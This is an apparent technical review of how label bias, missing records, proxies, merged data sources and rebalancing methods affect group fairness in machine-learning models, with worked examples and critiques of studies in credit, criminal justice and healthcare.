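Label bias occurs when recorded outcomes are consistently wrong for one group. It is a particular danger in records about people because the labels often come from institutions that treated groups differently. For example, police records show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime, and insurance records show what an insurer paid for rather than who was ill.

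Missing information also makes predictions about people difficult. A loan application does not settle whether the applicant will repay, whereas a clear photograph usually contains enough information to identify someone.

### Outcomes that the features do not settle

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) argued that this difference determines whether more data can close a gap. They treated the noise in tasks such as vision and speech as zero, so larger and more representative datasets should eventually reduce every group's error to zero. This is an idealisation, since some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify. But the noise in census records is almost certainly far higher, so even the best model will misclassify some people, and its error rate may be higher for one group than for another.

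Suppose everyone has either a strong or a weak record, and 80% of people with strong records have a high income, compared with 20% of people with weak records. The best model predicts a high income for everyone with a strong record and nobody else. In group A, half the people have strong records, so among 1,000 of them the model finds 400 high earners and misses 100. In group B, only a fifth have strong records, so among 1,000 people it finds 160 high earners and misses 160.

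The true positive rate is therefore 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The labels are correct, the model knows the exact probabilities, and its error rate is 20% in both groups. The equal opportunity gap is still 30 percentage points, and adding more records would not change it. Ding and colleagues cite a general theorem that if an outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot have equal error rates across groups and also give scores that mean the same thing in each.

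They also compared a small dataset with a large one for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The small one was their reconstruction of the Adult data, with 49,531 people surveyed in 1994, and the large one had 1,599,229 people surveyed in 2018. The true positive rate rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for white people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, so the gap widened from 11.5 points to 14.8.

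This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the data also came from different surveys 24 years apart, and $50,000 was no longer such a high income. About 24% of people earned more than that in the 1994 data, compared with about 37% in the 2018 data. When Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold within the 1994 data, the gaps changed substantially. The comparison shows that a very large dataset can have a wide gap, but the extra 1.5 million records may still have narrowed it. Training on random samples of increasing size from the 2018 survey would have been a better test.

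### Removing a group from the training data

The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* were better controlled. The researchers used seven datasets and split one of them into groups in two different ways, which gave eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records and left the test set unchanged. In a separate experiment, they kept all the records but flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They trained each model ten times, without group membership as an input.

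The table shows the average equal opportunity gap in percentage points. The models were neural networks for the two image datasets (the last two rows) and logistic regression for the rest.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | All records | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
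| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Crime (local crime rates), non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Removing four-fifths of a group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. The gap increased most when the researchers removed every woman from the Adult training data. The model then identified 41% of high-earning women instead of 53%, while the figure for men barely changed. This may be because Adult has a family relationship column with separate values for "husband" and "wife", and a model trained without any examples of wives cannot learn how that value relates to income.

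Removing all the unmarried people from the training data had the opposite effect, raising the share of unmarried high earners that the model found from 29% to 37%. In this dataset 45% of married people had a high income, compared with 7% of the others, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more readily.

### What the null results leave open

These experiments tested imbalance much more than scarcity. With 80% of the women removed, the Adult training set still contained more than 2,000 women, including over 250 high earners. Chen and colleagues found that the gap on the same task narrowed as their sample grew, but they started with only about 33 high-earning women. The two results are compatible if a few hundred examples are enough for this task. The researchers did not test removal rates between 80% and 100%, where scarcity would have begun to matter.

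Some of the test groups were also very small. The German dataset has 1,000 loan applicants, so a test set of one tenth includes about 19 people aged 25 or under, about 11 of whom were good credit risks. Changing the prediction for one of those 11 moves the group's true positive rate by 9 percentage points. The gap varied so much between the ten runs that the experiment could easily have missed a real change of 9 points on this dataset or 11 on the crime data. The estimates for the Adult dataset are much more precise.

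The use of simple models is a less convincing explanation for the null results. The researchers repeated the tabular experiments with random forests and support vector classifiers, which can fit more complicated patterns. Removing every woman from the Adult dataset produced wider gaps of 30 and 25 points, but removing 80% of them still added only about 2 points. These models showed no clear increase on the other tabular datasets either.

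The results depended partly on the choice of measure. For skin conditions, the equal opportunity gap did not change significantly, but removing only 20% of the dark-skin images moved the gap in balanced accuracy from 1 point in favour of dark skin to 3 points in favour of light skin.

The researchers warned developers not to treat the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommended using scarce records from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, where records from a few dozen more people can make an audit much more reliable.

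### Wrong labels and proxies

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels in the Adult dataset widened the gap for women as much as removing all the women did. The increase was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons. This happens partly because a small error in the labels can reverse a close prediction.

Suppose 60% of women with certain features have a high income, so the most accurate model predicts a high income for all of them. If a fifth of high-earning women are mislabelled as low earners, only 48% of this group are recorded as high earners. A model that can distinguish women from men will then predict a low income for the whole group. The same happens to every woman whose true chance of a high income is between 50% and 62.5%. More records with the same errors only make the estimate of 48% more precise. If the features fully determined income, the recorded share of high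 earners among women whose features indicate a high income would fall from 100% to 80%, and the model would still predict correctly.

A model can distinguish women from men even if the developer deletes the column for sex, because other features, alone or in combination, may act as proxies that reveal group membership. To measure the strength of the proxies, the researchers trained a second model to predict the group from the other features. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and almost 1 for sex in the chest X-rays, but only about 0.7 for race in COMPAS and Folktables. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

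Where proxies are weak, the model applies what it learns from the wrong labels to both groups. The gap between the groups then changes less, but the predictions can still be very poor. In COMPAS, a positive label means that the defendant did not reoffend. When the researchers flipped all the positive labels of Black defendants, the share of non-reoffenders that the model identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap narrowed from 17 points to 15, which would look like a slight improvement in an audit that measured only the gap.

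The eight comparisons differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies. A more direct test removed the features most closely related to group membership, one at a time. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels widened the gap less. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that classify disease. Its experiments mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases. The more easily a model could separate the two groups, the more the errors harmed that group. When the groups were hard to separate, the other group's correct labels mostly made up for the errors.

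Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the data also matters most when the model separates the groups. So the groups that most need their own records may also be the most vulnerable to errors in them.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* concludes that adding a group's records without checking the labels can do more harm than good. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. In five of those six, however, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for harm is weak. In the sixth, which concerned unmarried people in the Adult dataset, leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 13 points, but it also narrowed the gap by 7 points with the original labels. A safer conclusion is that adding mislabelled records often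 failed to help.

A developer may not notice label bias, because test records usually come from the same source as the training records and contain the same errors. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* calls this the "biased ruler" effect. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing labels with a model's most confident predictions to look for suspicious ones. This comparison needs no clean labels, but their method of reducing the disparity works only if the developer correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels.

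### Positive cases that go missing

Records can also go missing in a way that depends on the outcome. For example, if a company's best female employees tend to leave before their first appraisal, its files will contain too few successful women. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied datasets that lose some of the positive cases from a disadvantaged group but keep the negative ones. They call this under-representation bias. The problem arises because the loss makes success look rarer in the group than it is, not because the group makes up a smaller share of the data.

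In their example, even the best possible rule is wrong about one person in three. Among 900 members of the disadvantaged group for whom this rule predicts a positive outcome, it is right about 600 and wrong about 300. If only a third of the positive cases reach the dataset, it will contain 200 positives and 300 negatives from these people. A model that minimises its errors will therefore predict a negative outcome for them, and so for the whole group. Ten times as much data would contain 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives and lead to the same prediction.

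In general, the prediction reverses when β(1 − η) < η, where η is the error rate of the best rule and β is the proportion of positive cases that remain in the data. With no noise, η is zero and the reversal cannot happen. It would then be possible to learn from the remaining positive cases, provided there were enough of them.

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can solve the problem. The developer requires the model to have the same true positive rate in both groups, measured on the biased data. The best rule still passes this test because the missing cases are a random selection of the group's positives. A rule that finds two-thirds of all the positives will also find two-thirds of the survivors. But a model that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group fails unless it also rejects everyone in the advantaged group, which would cause many more errors. With missing positives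 alone, the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. The first term is the cost of rejecting the advantaged group, and the second is the cost or benefit of rejecting the disadvantaged one. If the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of the population in the example, the left-hand side is about 0.22, so the constraint works.

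The constraint can also correct wrong labels, alone or combined with missing cases. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the constraint works however many positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. The proof assumes unlimited data, so a developer who uses the constraint may still benefit from more records, even if they contain the same bias.

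The other assumptions are stricter. The true outcome must be equally common in both groups, and the best rule must make errors at the same rate in both, spread evenly among people. Records must also go missing at random among the group's positives, which would not happen if the strongest candidates were the most likely to leave. If success is more common in one group, as in the example of strong and weak records, the constraint would push the model away from the best predictions. Blum and Stangl suggest that equal rates are plausible for certain offences, because arrest rates differ greatly between groups that seem to commit them about equally often. The biased data alone cannot show whether the true rates are equal.

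### Health costs as a measure of need

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts how much a patient's care will cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

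The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had an equal chance of selection, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

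The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit that compared the predictions with the labels would have found little wrong, and training on data from more patients would have improved only the predictions of cost.

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and features. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% in the one that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% in the one that predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

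The manufacturer then checked its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the sample and features but changed the label to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the new label will still understate their needs. Blood tests and blood pressure readings supported the finding that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but these measurements also exist only for patients who receive care.

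### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) investigated whether some groups' credit files contain too little information for accurate predictions. They used the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to test how well a widely used credit score predicted which mortgage applicants would later default. The score's AUC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

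Lenders never learn whether the people they reject would have repaid a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. This let them test the score on rejected applicants as well as approved ones, though falling behind on other debts is an imperfect guide to mortgage default.

They then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, about 84,000 of them from minorities. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight barely changed the difference in accuracy. When they cut the majority's training sample to the size of the minority's, the majority's model became only slightly less accurate. A sample of that size was evidently large enough, so a shortage of minority applicants cannot explain the gap.

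Blattner and Nelson roughly calculate that differences in the contents of credit files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minorities and 53% for low-income applicants. The credit score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made their future behaviour harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

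The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults. This may be because minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee, or because some lenders do not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. But adding records of payday loans, a common form of unreported borrowing, did not narrow the gap. Additional features therefore help only if they contain information missing from the existing file.

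Blattner and Nelson used an economic model of mortgage lending to estimate that disparities in approval rates would shrink by about half if credit scores were equally precise for all groups. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that default risk and errors in the scores follow bell curves. Collecting the missing information is also difficult, because a credit file grows mainly when its owner borrows, so an applicant whom lenders reject for a thin file loses the chance to add to it.

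## Adding data from other sources

A hospital with only 500 records from a badly served group may need years to collect another 500, so developers often add records from other hospitals, regions or periods. The larger sample reduces variance, but the new records may differ from those the model will be used on. This difference, called distribution shift, can add an error that more records from the same outside source will not remove.

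### How a second hospital can mislead a model

Suppose hospital A wants to predict which intensive care patients will die. It has 900 records from the majority group and 100 from a minority group, and 10% of each group died. Hospital B offers another 1,000 records, half of them from the minority group. Only 2% of each group died there because hospital B admits milder cases, but its records don't include how severe each case was.

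Adding hospital B's data would raise the minority's count from 100 to 600 and its share from 10% to 30%. But a model without data on which hospital each patient attended will learn each group's average risk across both hospitals, which is 3.3% for the minority (20 deaths among 600 patients) and 7.1% for the majority (100 deaths among 1,400). If hospital A gives extra monitoring to anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, every majority patient will get it and no minority patient will, although both groups face the same risk there.

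With hospital A's records alone, the estimate for the minority has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Adding hospital B's records cuts the standard error to 0.7 points but makes the estimate 6.7 points too low. More records from hospital B would move the estimate closer to 2%.

Merging can still reduce error when the shift is smaller. If 8% of hospital B's patients had died, the merged estimate for the minority would be 8.3%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Its typical error, counting both the shift and sampling error, would be about 2 points, compared with 3 before the merger.

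### When outside records improve overall accuracy

*The Data Addition Dilemma* tested such mergers on 12 American hospitals from eICU, a database of intensive care records. At one hospital 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5% to 10% at the others. The researchers trained models on 1,500 patients from one hospital, then added patients from another. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC of a logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

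The researchers looked for a way to choose a good source in advance. Differences between hospitals in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer. How easily a classifier could tell the two hospitals' records apart was a better predictor, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

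Outside records also help less once a hospital has enough of its own. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) added 55,832 American records to data from a hospital in Dresden. The American records improved logistic regression's predictions of deaths only until the hospital had about 500 patients of its own. The threshold was about 1,250 patients for a more flexible model and 4,250 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Above these thresholds, models trained only on Dresden patients did better.

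Older records can cause similar problems. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work. AUC was about 0.04 lower when the test records came from a later period than the training records, rather than from the same period. Differences between the centres mattered less here, as adding the patient's centre to the model's inputs changed the median AUC by less than 0.001.

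### Effects on individual groups

Merging datasets can improve overall accuracy and still harm a group. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) measured accuracy by race using data from the 12 eICU hospitals. For each hospital, they trained three types of model on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 patients from another hospital, and tested on 400 from the original one. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital instead.

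At hospital 458, every added source made logistic regression more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but almost every one made it less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, accuracy for Black patients and the "Other" group sometimes fell even when the added patients came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain those drops.

Tan and colleagues then tested three rules for choosing a source: pick the hospital with the highest share of patients from the group, the most patients from the group, or the patients from the group who most resemble the target hospital's. None of the rules reliably predicted which additions would help, except that with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences of measurements, all three predicted gains for Black patients. Black patients made up 1% to 53% of a hospital's records, compared with 2% to 20%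 for the "Other" group, so the rules could draw on larger differences between hospitals.

The small test sets make the harm at hospital 458 uncertain. About 5% of its patients were recorded as "Other", or roughly 21 in a test set of 400, so one changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by almost 5 points. The near-unanimous result is also less convincing because each comparison used the same original model. If that model did unusually well on those few patients by chance, almost any new model would look worse. Averaging over five rounds of training reduces the noise, but the hospital had only 132 such patients in total.

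Noise can also hide a real pattern, so the failure of the three rules does not prove that a group's own records are unhelpful. The group results in *The Data Addition Dilemma* have the same weakness. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 and lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Three changed predictions among 12 patients would produce the rise, and two among eight would produce the fall. The researchers thought small samples probably explained the fall.

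Tan and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as separate sources. The effects of adding data again differed between groups. But this test adds little evidence, because the urgent admissions included only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, and two of the paper's tables list the same changes under different groups.

### Mean discrepancy

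Tan and colleagues proposed that differences in outcome rates explain many of the failures. They measured mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that a model predicts will die and the share that actually dies. If a model predicts that 2% of a group will die and 10% do, at least 8% of its predictions must be wrong. In general, for a group of n patients with FP false alarms and FN missed deaths,

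|FP − FN|/n ≤ (FP + FN)/n.

The left-hand side is the mean discrepancy and the right-hand side is the error rate, so a large discrepancy limits how accurate the model can be. The error rate can still be high when the discrepancy is small, because opposite errors, such as ten false alarms and ten missed deaths, cancel out in the mean.

When an added source reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because deaths are rare and a model that predicts survival for everyone has a discrepancy equal to its error rate.

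The researchers suggest choosing the source that reduces the discrepancy most. But to find it, a developer must train a model with each candidate source and compare its predictions with the group's real outcomes. With the same information, the developer could simply measure accuracy. Mean discrepancy is more useful for diagnosis because it shows when a model's errors are mostly in one direction, which a developer may be able to correct without more data.

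### Recalibration after a merger

Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. Tan and colleagues fitted a correction curve to 200 patients kept out of training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group. Each cell gives the change without recalibration, then with it.

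| Added source | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 and +3.4 | +6.1 and +8.7 | +2.3 and +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 and +1.5 | +1.2 and +0.1 | +0.7 and +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 and −5.9 | −3.4 and −13.0 | −3.4 and +1.2 |

The researchers concluded that choosing a good data source matters more than recalibration, and that the two generally work best together. The figures clearly support combining them only for white patients. For the "Other" group, recalibration improved the best result but made the worst one much worse. For Black patients, it improved only the median.

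This may be because the 200 patients came from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The correction was therefore based on the average of the two hospitals rather than on the hospital where the model would be used, and on very few patients from the smaller groups.

The gap between the best and worst sources also exaggerates how much a developer could gain by choosing well, because the researchers identified them after seeing the results. If adding data had no real effect and 12 measured changes varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best and worst would still average about +4 and −4. Those values are close to the figures for Black patients without recalibration.

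Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues offer a correction that aims at the local outcome rate instead:

logit(corrected risk) = logit(predicted risk) − logit(training rate) + logit(local rate),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They tested it by leaving each medical centre out of training in turn. Where the local rate of antibiotic resistance differed from the training rate by at least 3 points, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 6.1 points to 3.7. They used each centre's true rate, which a real user would have to estimate.

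In the example of hospitals A and B, 6% of the patients in the merged data died, compared with 10% at hospital A. Applying one correction to everyone raises the majority's predicted risk from 7.1% to 11.8% and the minority's from 3.3% to 5.7%. The minority's predicted risk is still far too low, because the merger distorted the two groups' rates by different amounts. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports the same problem on standard datasets when outcome rates shift differently in each group.

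Correcting each group separately would bring both risks to 10%. But hospital A would have to estimate the minority's death rate from its own 100 records, and the standard error would again be 3 points. Hospital B's records can still help the model learn which minority patients are at higher risk than others, if the same signs indicate danger at both hospitals. Similarly, in Rolf and colleagues' linear model, groups share slopes but each needs its own records to set its intercept.

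### When an image reveals its source

A model can learn to recognise which hospital a record came from without being told. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models on four chest X-ray datasets, singly and in pairs, to predict nine diagnostic labels. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each of two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test set included images from that hospital.

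The researchers blamed a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect the disease. For example, pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one hospital's dataset and 1.3% in another's. A model trained on both can lower its average error by recognising the first hospital's images and predicting pneumonia more often for them. This helps with ill patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but causes mistakes for everyone else. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 cases.

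A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One trained to identify which of the four datasets an image belonged to was right 73% of the time when it saw only the central eight by eight pixels. Compton and colleagues did not study demographic groups, but if most minority patients attend one of the hospitals, the same shortcut could create a disparity between minority and majority patients.

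They tried to break the correlation by discarding images without the disease until it was equally common in both datasets. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful mergers, but only 33 then did better than a model trained on one hospital. Discarding images also leaves less training data, and among the 61 mergers that had not done harm, balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 26.

The correlation between source and label is strongest when a developer adds only positive cases. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, added images of abnormal breasts from two outside datasets to a Canadian screening dataset that had few suspicious cases. Because all the added images were positive, a model could classify them by source alone. On Canadian test images, AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

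Recalibration might repair some of this damage. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) studied models that detect a collapsed lung partly from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. They recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and fell from nearly 1 to 0.73 where it gives the right one. The models had evidently learned real signs of disease as well as the shortcut. The test sets had only 100 images each, and they did not test whether the method works for differences between hospitals.

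### Checks before merging sources

Before merging the datasets, a developer should set aside test records from the target population. If the test set mixes sources, the model could score higher by recognising which source a record came from.

The developer should next compare outcome rates for each group at each source. In the example, this would show that 10% of minority patients died at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. The developer should also find out whether the difference reflects sicker patients, different treatment or a different way of recording the outcome, because correcting for the local rate assumes that only the rate differs.

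The same feature can also differ in meaning between sources. Bohlen and colleagues found that low oxygen settings predicted a higher risk of death in the American data but a lower risk in Dresden, probably because the hospitals recorded patients without ventilators differently. Albumin, a blood protein, also had opposite relationships with death at the two sites, although its values were distributed similarly. Comparing averages would not have revealed this difference, but fitting a simple model to each source and comparing the direction of each feature's effect can.

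Some sources may lack a feature altogether. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues dropped vital signs from their pooled models because one of the four centres had not supplied them. Pooling data this way adds patients but removes information about each one, which can raise the noise for everybody.

Another check is to train a classifier to identify each record's source. If it succeeds easily and outcome rates differ between sources, a model trained on the combined data could use the source as a shortcut for predicting the outcome. This alone is not sufficient reason to reject a source, since Compton and colleagues' models could distinguish all four X-ray datasets and most mergers still did not harm the worst-performing group.

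Developers can give some outside records more influence than others. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) found that matching records across sites was more robust than pooling them. In simulations, *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) gave more weight to models from sites that resembled the target. This beat pooling when the sites differed substantially, but only if some records from the target site were available.

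Finally, the developer should train the model several times with each source and several times without it, then compare every group's error rate and mean discrepancy on the local test set. If a group has few local records, the hospital may need to save them for this test and for recalibration, and train mostly on outside data.

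## Rebalancing without collecting new data

A hospital with no suitable outside records can still change how much each of its own records influences the model. Developers often try this first because it needs few resources and no new patients.

### What the methods do

Suppose a training set has 1,000 majority records and 100 minority records. Undersampling randomly discards 900 majority records, leaving 100 from each group for training. Oversampling keeps every majority record and copies each minority record until it appears ten times. Reweighting has much the same effect as oversampling without the copies, because it multiplies the error on each minority record by ten in the total error that training is meant to reduce.

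Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights as training goes on. The computer measures each group's average loss, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, updates the model and repeats. The aim is to find the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 0.5 on the minority, and another has 0.3 on both. Ordinary training prefers the first, whose average loss over the 1,100 records is 0.14. Group DRO prefers the second. Abernethy and colleagues had the same aim, but pursued it by choosing which group to sample from next.

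Developers can also create synthetic records. A popular technique called SMOTE takes a real record, finds similar ones with the same outcome and creates a new record at a random point between the original and one of the others. A patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 130 and one aged 70 with 150 might produce a synthetic patient aged 63 with 136.

### Extra weight is not extra information

In the college example, minority students average a grade of 3.4 and majority students with the same test score average 3.0. If grades within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 minority students has a standard error of 0.05. Ten copies of each student give the same average, so the standard error is still 0.05. Calculating it as if the 1,000 rows were 1,000 different students would wrongly give 0.016.

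The table shows what happens to a model that must make one prediction for both groups.

| Method | Different minority and majority students | Prediction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 and 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.015 |
| Undersampling | 100 and 100 | 3.20 | 0.035 |
| Tenfold copies or weights | 100 and 1,000 | 3.20 | 0.026 |
| 900 new minority students | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3.20 | 0.011 |

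All three ways of balancing move the prediction to the midpoint between the groups. But copying or discarding records makes the prediction less certain, while recruiting new students makes it more certain. Rebalancing existing data can therefore help if the majority dominates a shared model, but not if the minority's errors come from variance, because the model still has only 100 minority students to learn from.

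If a developer copies records before splitting the data, the same person's record can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model will look better than it is.

### Why large models can ignore the weights

Many neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training example. The loss on each example is then almost zero, and it stays almost zero even if the example is given ten times the weight.

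Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this problem with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The groups were combinations of sex and hair colour, so the classes were imbalanced as well as the groups. When the researchers trained until the network fitted nearly every photograph, worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they stopped training early, it was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with group DRO. Average accuracy was then 94.6% with ordinary training and 91.8% with group DRO, which was slightly less accurate on the other groups.

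Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used mathematics to analyse a simple case, logistic regression with enough features to fit every training example. Training pushes this model towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so changing their weights does not move it, but removing some of them can.

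The researchers also proposed that large models learn rules that fail on minorities because training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions to memorise. Their second dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background is misleading in 240 of them. If the bird's shape were misleading in 10%, or about 480, a model that relied on the background would have less to memorise. Undersampling leaves 56 images of each combination of bird and background, 224 in all. The background is misleading in 112 of these, and at the same 10% rate the shape would be misleading in about 22, so a model that relied on shape would now have less to memorise.

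The experiments fitted this account. With reweighting on CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for a small network and over 60% for the largest networks. A large network trained on an undersampled set, containing 3.4% of the photographs, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was about the same as the small network's (11.1% against 11.3%).

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers when extreme values are fairly common. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, which can shift the decision boundary so that it fits the smaller group poorly.

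### How the simple methods compare

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares the methods on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, with 50 combinations of training settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets, first for the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, then for those with the highest average accuracy.

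| Method | Settings chosen for the worst group | Settings chosen for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting outcomes only | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Undersampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO leads only because of its results on one dataset, MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. On the other three datasets, undersampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Undersampling was also about seven times faster to train, and it was the only method that did nearly as well without early stopping or other limits on memorisation as with them.

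The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. With well-chosen settings, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 25% to 41% in the 2019 study. But choosing settings this way requires validation records with group labels, which is another reason to save scarce minority records for testing.

Idrissi and colleagues took the success of undersampling as a reason to doubt the mantra "just collect more data". Their results do give reason to doubt the value of collecting more of the same mixture, since that would preserve the misleading pattern. They did not test the effect of adding more photographs of blond men. Their networks had also been trained beforehand on large collections of other images or text, which may be why so few examples were enough.

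### Patterns that balancing leaves in place

A developer can balance a dataset only on attributes that someone has recorded. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained networks to name objects in one set of photographs (COCO) and activities in another (imSitu). They then trained a classifier to predict from the networks' output whether a photograph showed a man or a woman.

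Some of this guessing is possible even from correct labels, because women appear more often with certain objects. The researchers therefore randomly changed the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the network's output, and measured how much better the classifier guessed from the output than from the changed labels. On COCO, the difference was 9.9 percentage points before balancing and 10.4 after each object appeared about equally often with men and women. On imSitu, it rose from 20.5 to 21.6.

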